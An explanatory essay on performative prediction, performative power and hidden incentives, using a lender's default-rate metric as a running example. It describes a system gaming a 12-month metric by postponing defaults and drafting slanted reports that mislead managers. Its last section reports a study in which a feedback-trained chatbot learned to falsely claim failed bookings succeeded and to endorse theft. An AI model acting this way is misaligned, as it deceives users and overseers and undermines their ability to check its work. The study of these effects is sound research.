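# Whether a company can limit how a learning system affects the results it is deployed to deliver

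## What it means to limit a learning system's influence

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data or feedback, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Lenders use learning systems to decide on loan applications, and retailers use them to set prices. Each company wants its system to deliver some result in the world, called the target outcome, and the system can do this only by affecting that outcome. Managers may still object to some of the ways it does so, or to the size or suddenness of the effect. A system's influence is the difference its actions make to an outcome, compared with a stated alternative such as the company's previous rules.

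### Written rules and learned behaviour

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. A manager can read that rule, work out whom it will turn away and change the threshold the same afternoon. With a learning system, the programmers supply records of past loans and a measure, which is the number that stands for the target outcome when they train or judge the system. A training procedure then adjusts the model until the measure improves, and nobody chooses the rule that results. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between rule-based systems, whose rules people define, and learned models, which derive their rules from data with minimal human input. Giannelia (2025) points out a practical consequence in *How Organizations Gain Value from Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary code stays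 fairly stable once debugged, but a system that processes changing data can give output that its owners did not predict, so they have to keep monitoring it after they install it.

A system needs very little freedom for this to happen. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described game-playing programs that weighed a fixed list of factors supplied by the programmer, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, each program stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights were associated with winning. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He was arguing against a popular belief that a machine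 can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore step in and correct it whenever they like.

A company cannot solve the problem by demanding that its system have no influence on the target outcome. A lending system that made no difference to defaults would be worth nothing to the lender. Wiener found the same tension in slavery, where the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and also wholly obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." But a business can settle for less than complete subservience. It can let the system affect defaults and still limit three things about the effect:

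- the routes, meaning the causal paths that lead from the system's actions to the measure;
- the size, for which researchers have a formal quantity, performative power (the largest average change in a population that any of the permitted actions could cause);
- the speed, since new loan terms that reach 100 borrowers in the first month leave time to notice a mistake, and terms that reach every borrower overnight do not.

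### A lender and four routes to a lower default rate

Suppose a lender receives 30,000 applications a month and approves a third of them for loans of $5,000 each, so it lends $50 million a month to 10,000 borrowers. A learning system decides which applications to approve and on what terms, and managers judge the system by the share of borrowers who default within 12 months. Each percentage point of that default rate equals 100 borrowers and $500,000 of a month's lending.

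The lender's target outcome is fewer defaults over the whole life of its loans. Its measure stops at month 12 because managers cannot wait several years to learn whether the system works. But the measure can improve while the target outcome gets worse. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener feared the same of machines that learn warfare from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules while the country loses everything it cares about, including its survival.

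The system's decisions can lower the 12-month figure by at least four routes. One is good selection, which is what the lender bought the system for. The model picks out applicants who are likely to repay and gives them terms they can afford, so the measure and the target outcome improve together. This route is intended, in the sense that the company would approve of it.

Loan terms also change what borrowers do after they sign. An instalment due the day after payday is easier to pay, and most lenders would welcome that effect. A late fee so harsh that borrowers pay this lender first and fall behind on their rent could lower the default rate by just as much. The harsh fee is steering, which means improving the measure by changing people or data instead of by predicting or serving them better. The lender has to decide how much influence is acceptable between these two cases, and it cannot tell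 from the default rate.

The system can also improve the 12-month figure by postponing defaults. Ignoring interest, a $5,000 loan repaid in equal instalments over 24 months costs the borrower about $208 a month. If the system instead sets instalments at $50 for the first year, the borrower owes about $367 a month in the second. Few people miss a $50 payment, so the 12-month figure looks excellent. Borrowers who cannot pay $367 default in month 13 or later, when the measure no longer counts them. They also owe more when they default, because $4,400 is still outstanding after a year, compared with $2,500 under equal instalments. The lender may well lose more money than before even though the figure has improved.

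The remaining way the system can affect results is through the lender's own managers. Suppose it also drafts their monthly report and the shortlist of lending policies from which they choose. If the report leaves rescheduled loans out of the count, the reported default rate falls even though borrowers have repaid nothing more. If the shortlist omits the cautious policies, managers may accept terms they would have rejected after seeing a fuller list. This can happen without any intent to mislead, as long as slanted reports coincide with better figures and a person or training procedure keeps whatever coincides with better figures.

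### Deciding, foreseeing and stopping

A manager who claims to control a learning system may mean that the company decides what the system is allowed to do, that managers can foresee what it will do, or that they can correct or stop it before it does harm. A company can have one of these kinds of control without the others.

The lender can, for instance, forbid instalments below a certain floor without knowing how the model ranks applicants. Similarly, after its image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, Google reportedly blocked the category. Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to show that outsiders could not tell from the repair whether the engineers had failed to find a fuller solution or had not devoted the resources to one. Yet much of the appeal of such a block is that nobody needs to understand the model to use it.

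Foresight is harder to achieve. Grote and her co-authors take their definition of control from psychology, where people control a situation if they understand what is happening and can influence it predictably. They distinguish this from managerial control, which means constraining what other people do. In their view, learning systems weaken psychological control even for the engineers who build them, because the data a system gathers in use keep changing it. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how much foresight any particular business loses.

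*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls for people to supervise an application whenever it is running and to be able to switch off part or all of it. Wiener would have called this necessary but insufficient, because an operator with a working switch also needs timely information. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

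The lender's information arrives very late. The 12-month figure for January's loans is complete only at the end of the following January, and by then the lender has made another 120,000 loans worth $600 million. Switching the system off at that point stops new lending but leaves those contracts in force. Wiener worried chiefly about machines that act faster than their operators, but he added that the same problem arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. This applies to lending, where a decision may take seconds and its result takes a year.

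Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours, exchanges with users had led it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft quickly shut it down. Dhar (2016), in *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?*, took the episode as a sign that adaptive learning machines are very hard to control in complex environments. This is a fair judgment of Microsoft's foresight, but the company was still able to stop the system within a day. It helped that the failure was public and immediate, unlike a rise in defaults in month 13.

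Control can also be understood more widely as control over results, with the software only a means to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. On this definition, the lender's managers could keep the system within every permission they had set and still lose control of repayment, the result they cared about. Because control is relative to who has it, a borrower who skips the rent to avoid a late fee has lost some control of the household budget even if the lender keeps control of its default rate.

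### The origins of the question

In his best-known sentence on the subject, Wiener described "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" once we have started it. (Dhar, among others, quotes it as "interfere effectively".) He wrote that we cannot interfere because the action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete. Anyone who uses such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

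Wiener's warning applies only to machines that people cannot interfere with, so a company can stay safe either by giving the system exactly the right purpose or by keeping the ability to interfere. The lender's 12-month figure is an imitation of its purpose in Wiener's sense, and any figure that arrives soon enough to be useful will be an imitation to some degree. Safety therefore depends heavily on the ability to interfere. Wiener's evidence in 1960 consisted of game-playing programs, fables and imagined factories. It gives good reason to expect the problem but does not show how common it would be in business.

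*Managing Artificial Intelligence* (Berente, Gu and colleagues, 2021), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *MIS Quarterly*, describes the manager's task as making decisions about three interdependent facets of AI: autonomy, learning and inscrutability. Autonomy is a system's power to decide. *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Businesses* (2020) gives a medical example, in which one system might decide a patient's treatment with no human review and another might only suggest it. A doctor or loan officer with the formal right to overrule a system may still lack real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. Learning covers how the system's behaviour comes from data, and in changing environments it often continues after the system goes into use. Inscrutability, in the definition quoted by Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors, is a lack of intelligibility relative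 to a specific party, so a loan officer may not understand a model that its developers can follow.

The facets depend on one another. Letting the lender's system set instalments is riskier if it retrains every night, because yesterday's tests were run on a different model. If nobody can interpret the model either, the lender has little besides those tests to rely on. Managers who want to give the system wide discretion can compensate by limiting other facets, for example by keeping its behaviour fixed between tested releases. Wiener thought the loss of control followed from what machines can do, whereas Berente and colleagues think it depends on choices that managers make. Their view is more hopeful, and it also makes managers answerable for the result.

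### When a limit is credible

A limit is credible if it would hold even when the company would gain from breaking it, and if those who rely on it can check that it holds. Say the lender adopts a rule that first-year instalments may never be lower than later ones. If the rule is only written in a policy document, it will hold until someone has a reason to break it. After a bad quarter, executives whose bonuses depend on the default figure could make the next year's figures look much better by allowing low early instalments for a while. These executives also have the power to suspend the rule, so a limit that binds only the software is not yet credible.

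Several groups have to believe in the limit, but some can check it more easily than others. Managers need to rely on it before they give the system more discretion, and they can inspect the system's decisions directly. The board sees mostly what managers pass on, which may include a report that the system drafted. A customer sees only one contract, and a regulator may be able to demand records, but usually only after the loans have been made.

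Outsiders may be unable to check a limit because of opacity or a lack of transparency. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that Berente's team distinguished opacity, where even the developers may be unable to follow the model's logic, from transparency, which concerns how much an organisation chooses to disclose. Better tools for explaining models may help with opacity, but they don't make a lender disclose its instalment schedules. Courts have sometimes refused to accept opacity as an excuse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a Dutch government system that judges found unlawful because it didn't give people the meaningful explanations they were entitled to under European data-protection law.

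The incentive to break a limit depends on who has to answer for the consequences. Grote and colleagues propose that risks fall when the same people have both control and accountability. They define accountability as the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. They cite the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots could not override flawed software, as a failure to give people enough control to meet their responsibility for safety. The lender faces the opposite risk, that someone has control without accountability. A manager who controls the outcome could approve low early instalments, collect a bonus on the 12-month figure and change jobs before month 13, without ever having to account for what happens next.

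## How much a system can change results, and how to measure it

Predictions about people can change what those people do. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which brought the idea into machine learning, opens with this example. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. Once a company acts on a model's predictions, they change the data the company will later use to judge the model.

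### Predictions that change their own targets

Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that statistics could not make economic forecasting reliable because a forecast published with authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

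A lender therefore cannot infer from accurate predictions that its system has no influence, since the system may have helped to make them accurate. Inaccurate predictions don't rule out influence either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers them extra care. If the care works, they are not readmitted and the predictions look wrong.

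Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model the company uses. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average error on D(θ), the cases that arise after people have reacted to the model. A company can lower this risk by fitting those cases better or by changing which cases arise.

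### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can also stand for a loan. Suppose the lender knows one thing about each borrower, x, which is +1 if the borrower has a steady job and −1 otherwise. The model predicts that the chance of repayment is 1/2 + θx, so θ determines how far apart it scores the two groups. The true chance is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the difference a steady job makes regardless of the model and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The model influences repayment because borrowers with better scores get better terms, which makes them more likely to repay.

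With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, 70 per cent of borrowers with steady jobs repay before the lender scores anyone, and 30 per cent of the others do. (The paper requires ε to be less than 0.3 here, but the formulas still work at 0.3.) Ordinary fitting on these records gives θ = 0.2, which matches the repayment rates exactly. But the average squared error after deployment is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.5.

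| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, steady job | Error on old records | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Ordinary fit | 0.2 | 70% | 76% | 0.210 | 0.186 |
| Fit that exploits influence | 0.5 | 100% | 85% | 0.300 | 0.150 |

The third model has the lowest error after deployment, even though its predictions are 15 points from the true repayment rate in each group, compared with 6 points for the ordinary fit. Its advantage comes from making borrowers more predictable. Repayment rises from 76 to 85 per cent among those with steady jobs and falls from 24 to 15 per cent among the others. Outcomes vary less when repayment rates are closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which reduces the error by 0.055. The worse predictions add 0.019, so the net reduction is 0.036.

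Both models use the same single fact about borrowers, so none of this gain comes from knowing more about them. If the two groups are equal in size, half of all borrowers repay under either model. The third model only steers, moving defaults from people with steady jobs to people without them.

The company's choice of model depends on how it tests them. The third model does worse on the old records than giving everyone the same score, so a manager who tried both models on those records would reject it. But it would have the lower error on live applicants, so a manager who ran both on them for a year and compared errors would keep it.

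Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) express this contrast as a formula in *Performative Power*. Let R(φ, θ) be the error of model θ on data that an earlier model φ produced. The error of θ after deployment is then PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]. They associate the first term with learning, because it depends on how well the model fits existing data, and the bracket with steering, because it is the change in error that comes from changing the data. The error after deployment is 0.300 − 0.150 for the third model and 0.210 − 0.024 for the ordinary fit. So even the ordinary fit's influence on the data lowers its error somewhat, though nobody set out to use that influence.

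A lender that kept refitting the model on fresh data would settle at θ = 0.286 in this example. The model would then predict that 78.6 per cent of borrowers with steady jobs will repay. This would match the repayment records exactly, even though 8.6 percentage points of that figure would result from the model's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a state to an echo chamber.

Squared error rewards predictability, but the lender's managers judge their system by its default rate, which rewards fewer defaults. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) separates forecasting outcomes accurately from bringing about good ones. A measure that only counts good outcomes does not show whether the forecasts were right. The paper calls any push towards an outcome steering, including a school's efforts to help a pupil graduate. The formula from Hardt and colleagues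 is equally broad, and its second term would include the effect of a convenient due date as well as a harsh late fee.

### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power, P, as a measure of how far a company could move a population if it tried. The formula is

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over every person u. (Strictly, the paper uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.) For the lender's loan terms, the parts could be as follows:

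- U is the population, here the 10,000 people who borrow in a given month.
- z(u) is what the lender records about borrower u under its current practice: 1 for a default within 12 months and 0 otherwise.
- F is the set of actions the lender permits, and z_f(u) is what it would have recorded about the same borrower if it had taken action f instead.
- dist is the distance between the two records. In this case it is 1 if the action changes the borrower's outcome and 0 if it does not.
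- E averages over chance, and dividing the sum by |U| averages over borrowers. P is the result for whichever permitted action has the largest average effect.

Suppose a harsh late fee would prevent 200 defaults and cause 100 others. The default rate would fall by only 1 point, but the fee would change 300 outcomes, so its average effect is 0.03. Suppose also that moving the due date would change 100 outcomes and that low first-year instalments would delay 400 defaults until after month 12. With all three actions permitted, P is 0.04, the figure for low instalments.

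If the lender forbids low instalments, P falls to 0.03. If it forbids moving the due date instead, P stays at 0.04. Because P is a maximum over permitted actions, forbidding an action can never raise it, as long as the starting point for comparison stays the same. This mathematical case for action limits holds however the company trained the model and whether or not anyone understands the model.

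For borrowers whom the lender has already approved, P also caps what the system can do to the default rate. No permitted change of terms can lower the rate by more than P, because each prevented default is one changed outcome. For models that a company judges by their prediction error, Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L·P

Here θ_SL is the model from ordinary fitting on past data, and θ_PO is the model with the lowest possible error after deployment, including any gain from steering. L is the most that a model's error can change when the data move by one unit. Each permitted model moves the population by at most P from where it is now. The populations that any two permitted models produce are therefore at most 2P apart, so a given model's error differs between them by at most 2·L·P. This means the error of θ_SL on its own population is at most 2·L·P higher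 than on the past data. On the past data, θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO, because the company chose it to minimize error there. The error of θ_PO on the past data is at most 2·L·P higher than on its own population. After deployment, the error of θ_SL therefore exceeds that of θ_PO by at most 4·L·P.

So if P is small, a company can gain little by steering and may as well use ordinary fitting. A company with a large P might still have little to gain, because the bound need not be tight, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. In the lending example, if the lender starts with no scoring and permits θ up to 0.5, then P is 0.15 and L is 1. The bound allows a gain of 0.6, but the actual gain was 0.036. With a much weaker influence of ε = 0.01, P is 0.005 and the bound is 0.02, which is low enough to rule out a large gain.

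The choice of z matters as much as the size of P. If z covers only payments to this lender, it won't show that a borrower skipped the rent to avoid a late fee. P is also an average, so terms that ruin 50 borrowers out of 10,000 add only 0.005 to it. And P does not distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so Hardt and colleagues warn that power and harm are separate concepts. Inferring harm from power takes further argument about what people value.

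### Competition, alternatives and personalisation

A company's power over people also depends on their alternatives. Hardt and colleagues study a simple model in which people spend money or effort to meet a company's requirements. If the company's service is worth γ to them and the best alternative is worth β, they will spend at most the difference, Δγ. Performative power is then at most 2·L·Δγ, where L now converts the amount spent on a change into the size of the change. Suppose a lender's loan is worth $300 to an applicant and a credit union's loan is worth $250. The applicant will spend at most $50 to qualify for the lender's loan. Without the credit union, the applicant would spend up to $300.

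In a version with one feature and a pass mark, a company that exploits its influence sets the mark exactly Δγ higher than accuracy alone would justify. In the extreme case, some people spend as much on qualifying for the service as it is worth to them.

Personalisation increases power. A single pass mark mainly affects people close to it, because others either pass already or are too far below it to try. If the company can set a separate rule for each person, it can push each of them as far as they are willing to go, and P reaches the highest value the model allows. Similarly, a system that writes individual terms for every borrower will tend to have more power than one that chooses among three standard contracts, even if both use the same data.

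Competition reduces power, and in the model two companies are enough to reduce it to zero. This resembles a classic result in economics, Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of identical goods drive the price down to cost. The result holds only if the services are perfect substitutes, everyone chooses the better offer, and neither company uses a rule that loses it money. In lending, these conditions could roughly hold before a borrower signs. Afterwards the borrower can't easily switch, so competition does little to restrain late fees. Competition also fails to reduce power if lenders collude, since together they have the power of a monopoly.

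### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures this kind of power in the context of a long dispute over Google's search results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the case depended on how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging results.

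The researchers had no access to Google's ranking system, so they wrote a browser extension that changed the results page on the user's computer. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and then showed the rearranged page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, others hid advertisements or shopping boxes, and a control group of searches stayed as they were. The team collected about 57,000 queries from 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024.

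Moving the first Google result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent (or 44 per cent, if calculated from the paper's rounded click rates of 43 per cent before and 24 per cent after). Moving it down two places cut them by more than half, close to what the Commission had reported for the United Kingdom. Moving it down one place on a page with ads and shopping boxes cut its clicks by 66 per cent compared with an unaltered ranking without them. The 66 per cent figure covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, which were 3.2 per cent of the total.

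The researchers recruited people they knew or contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public. Still, the effect is very large, and the experiment shows that outsiders can sometimes measure a company's influence without its cooperation. They can also use existing studies to do this. Hardt and colleagues reused earlier research on search advertising, in which showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second raised clicks by 21 per cent.

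Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a thought experiment to estimate how an effect on clicks translates into an effect on a rival's business. They suppose that 80 per cent of a shopping site's search visitors come through Google, that 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and that demotion reduces those visits by an average of four-fifths of 66 per cent. Multiplying these figures, they find that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic. Several of the inputs are assumptions, but the calculation shows that a company needs both a strong effect on each person and a large share of the people to have a large effect on a rival's business.

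### How the lender can measure its own influence

Outsiders cannot rearrange a lender's contracts with a browser extension, so the lender has to run the experiment itself. It also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, a difficulty that search engines do not face. Fybish and Susnjak note that when a lender follows its model, its data cover only the loans the model led it to approve. The lender can fill this gap with a holdout group, a set of randomly chosen cases that the system does not decide.

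Suppose the system rejects 20,000 applicants a month, and each month the lender picks 200 of them at random and approves them on its usual terms. If 10 per cent of the first 200 default, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6 to 14 per cent. After twelve months the group contains 2,400 people, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the range narrows to roughly 9 to 11 per cent.

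The lender can use this to estimate how much selection lowers its default rate. Suppose 6 per cent of the borrowers whom the system approves default on the same terms. If the lender had approved applicants at random, a third of its borrowers would have defaulted at 6 per cent and two-thirds at 10 per cent, an average of 8.7 per cent. Selection therefore lowers the default rate by 2.7 points. With one month's holdout group, the standard error of this estimate is 1.4 points, so the lender can't rule out that selection has no effect. With twelve months' groups, the standard error is 0.4 points and the effect is clear. The holdout groups require $1 million of extra lending a month, of which about $100,000 goes to people who default.

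The lender can use a second holdout group to measure how the system's loan terms affect defaults. Each month, it could give 500 approved borrowers its old standard contract instead of the terms the system chose. Over a year, this would estimate the effect to within about 0.6 percentage points either way. If the lender follows both these borrowers and those on the system's terms to month 24, it can also detect any defaults that low first-year instalments only postponed.

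Random choice is essential. Without it, approved and rejected applicants, or applicants on different terms, would differ for reasons unrelated to the system's influence. Kim and Perdomo, too, assume randomly assigned decisions in their method for learning how decisions change outcomes. The lender must also store every prediction with the applicant's details and the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that without a record of the predictions, an analyst can't separate their effect from that of the details they are based on. Even with a record, the analyst may be unable to separate the two if the model's score is a smooth, fixed function of those details, because similar applicants then never receive noticeably different scores.

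### What a holdout group misses

Slow effects are the most obvious gap. A year of holdout loans takes almost two years to produce a complete 12-month default rate, because December's borrowers only reach month 12 the following December. Full repayment takes a year longer. If the lender changes its model in the meantime, it will have accurately measured a system it no longer uses.

A holdout group also can't reveal effects that spread from one person to another. If applicants learn from friends or websites which answers raise their score, they will give those answers whether or not the lender later puts them in the holdout group, so the comparison will miss the change. A harsh late fee that leaves many tenants behind on rent may lead landlords to demand larger deposits from everyone. Both groups are then worse off, and the difference between them stays the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues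 likewise had to assume that rearranging the results of one search did not affect what people did in the next, which is partly why they kept their changes small. The Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed that the results had got worse.

An experiment also doesn't cover actions the company has not yet tried. Each experiment measures the effect of one action, whereas P is the maximum over all actions, so the measured effect is only a lower limit on P. A difference in default rates may understate even that one action's effect, because the defaults it prevents offset the defaults it causes. A manager who wants to promise that the system's influence stays below some level needs an upper limit, and no number of experiments on harmless actions can provide one. The lender should not test the most harmful terms on real borrowers to find it. It can get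 an upper limit only by restricting what the system may do and then reasoning about the worst effect the remaining actions could have.

Holdout groups of borrowers also do not measure the system's influence on managers. For that, the lender would need a different comparison, such as one between the monthly report the system drafts and a report staff compile from the same loan records.

### The trade-off between influence and learning

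A system with more influence also makes it harder for the company to learn from experience. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim. It examines how well a model fitted to a sample will work on the wider population when the sample, the population or both react to the model's predictions. A lender faces this question when it tries a system in one region before using it nationwide.

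The derived upper limits on the model's error grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. A larger sample normally shrinks such a limit towards zero, but here it does so only if the share of people who react also shrinks towards zero. If 3 per cent of borrowers react no matter how many the lender includes, extra data will not remove the uncertainty. In the worst case, people in the trial behave as the model predicts while people elsewhere do the opposite, so a successful trial is misleading.

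The team illustrated the result with records of 60,147 German job seekers, 1,816 of whom had at least one recorded detail change within 14 days. With 95 per cent confidence, the model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30, on a scale where guessing 50–50 scores 0.69. Ordinary sampling error accounted for 0.01 of that margin, and the 3 per cent of people whose records changed accounted for the other 0.29. The records included no actual predictions, so the researchers present this as an illustration of the formula, not a finding about job centres. The margin is also a worst case, and real errors could be far smaller.

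Rodemann and colleagues conclude from their mathematics that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the strongest guarantee, and that the data collected afterwards are most useful for estimating how many people react. For the lender, this is a reason to keep its original records and start the holdout groups on the first day. If it waits until the system has been deciding every application for several years, applicants and competitors will already have adapted, and the lender may no longer be able to find out what they would have done without the system.

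## How training finds routes that nobody chose

Performative power measures how much a company could change people's behaviour if it tried. The lender wants only accurate predictions and fits its model to records of past loans, so its managers may expect the system not to affect how borrowers behave. Whether they are right depends on the training method and on how they choose among finished models.

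### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learning systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will later receive. They distinguish three things that people often run together when they talk about a system's incentives:

- An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the measure.
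- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

Their main example is a news site whose system is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so accuracy rises if the unpredictable ones leave the site. That incentive exists whatever training method the company uses. Training that scores each recommendation only by the next click will normally hide the incentive from the system, because readers leave later, but training that compares systems by their accuracy over several weeks can reveal it. Even then, a system may not learn to drive those readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles would do so.

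The incentive to postpone defaults has been present since the lender's managers chose a measure that stops at month 12. Fitting a model to old records hides the incentive, because those records stay the same whatever terms the new model sets. But the lender can't confirm that the incentive is hidden from the fact that its system hasn't postponed any defaults so far, because a larger model or more training might still lead the system to do so. Changing the training method could also reveal the incentive, even if the measure stayed the same.

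### A test with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues built a simple prediction problem to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But the learner has a shortcut, because predicting above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number at the next step exactly 0, and so perfectly predictable.

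The second number has a variance of 1, so predicting a value c for it produces an average squared error of 1 + c². This error is 1 for an honest prediction of 0 and about 1.25 for a prediction just above 0.5. If the first number also has a variance of 1, honest predictions produce a total error of 2 per step, while the shortcut produces about 1.25. The learner loses some accuracy on the second number but gains more on the first, one step later.

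Ordinary training did not find the shortcut. After each step, it moves each prediction a little towards the number that has just appeared. Since the second number averages zero, these adjustments pull the prediction for that number back towards 0. The shortcut would reduce the error for the other number at the next step, but the adjustments don't account for that benefit. The learners almost never revealed the incentive, so they passed the test.

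The researchers then added population-based training, a widely used method that trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, it ranks the learners by their latest results, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. It then repeats the process. This selection is an outer loop, a process that keeps or discards models by their results. Some learners drift above 0.5 by chance and get low errors at the next step, so the outer loop copies them before ordinary training can pull them back. With large populations and short intervals between selections, the learners often failed the test, although the measure of error had not changed.

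A second test used a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's score and takes a whole point from the next. The researchers set the programs to maximize only the current round's score, so they should always have defected. Ordinary training again passed, but population-based training often failed. It sometimes failed even when selection took place after every round, which seems too soon for any delayed benefit to count. According to the researchers, this happens because a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit when selection takes place.

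In the same game, a standard method called Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop, although only from a starting point that the researchers had specially arranged. A company that sets its system to ignore the future therefore has some protection but no guarantee.

These tests are deliberately artificial. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and affected how often that type of reader came back. Adding population-based training to 20 recommenders made them accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than the others only when their accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and below that level they caused less. If the pattern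 holds elsewhere, a pilot with a weak model may give false reassurance about a stronger one. The simulation can't show how large such effects are on real sites, because the researchers wrote the readers' reactions into it. Their remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, worked well in the two small tests but not in this simulation.

### Managers as an outer loop

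Krueger and colleagues studied software that selects models and did not test human managers. But their outer loop only measures results, keeps the best models and builds on them. Managers do the same when they try several models on live customers and keep whichever scores best, so their own tests could plausibly reveal an incentive that training had hidden.

Suppose the lender trains 20 versions of its model on the same records and tries each on 500 of the month's 10,000 borrowers. For 19 of them, the underlying rate of default within 12 months is 6 per cent. The other version happens to set slightly lower first-year instalments. This postpones one default in six past month 12, so its rate is 5 per cent, although its borrowers are no more likely to repay.

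When each version has only 500 borrowers, luck affects the results more than the loan terms do. One of the 19 ordinary versions will probably have an unusually good month, and the postponing version has only about a one in five chance of the best figure. If a conscientious manager wants more data and pools a year of borrowers, 6,000 for each version, the postponing version has about a nine in ten chance of coming first. The larger test is better at finding the version with the lowest 12-month figure, which is the one that postpones defaults. If managers then derive the next 20 versions from the winner, some may set even lower early instalments.

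Nobody in this example chose to postpone defaults or trained a model to do so. The manager could truthfully tell the board that the lender had trained its models only to predict repayment, but that would leave out the release decisions, which selected models that postponed defaults.

This effect should be stronger when there is more selection. In Krueger's tests, the outer loop caused failures only with fairly large populations and short intervals. A retailer that tries hundreds of variants a week and automatically releases the winner is much closer to those conditions than a lender that compares two models once a year.

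### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The evidence so far comes from toy problems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because a developer can train them directly on people's reactions. Users give this feedback for free by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The training signal then includes an incentive to influence whoever gives the feedback, so no outer loop is needed to reveal it.

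In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training produces. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their scenarios. It talked with a second language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

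Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles in all four of the settings they had designed:

- When a booking tool failed, users gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should make the trip.
- Some users wanted approval for gambling, theft or drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it. In one conversation, it advised a pharmacist with a lottery habit on how to take medication from work and sell it.
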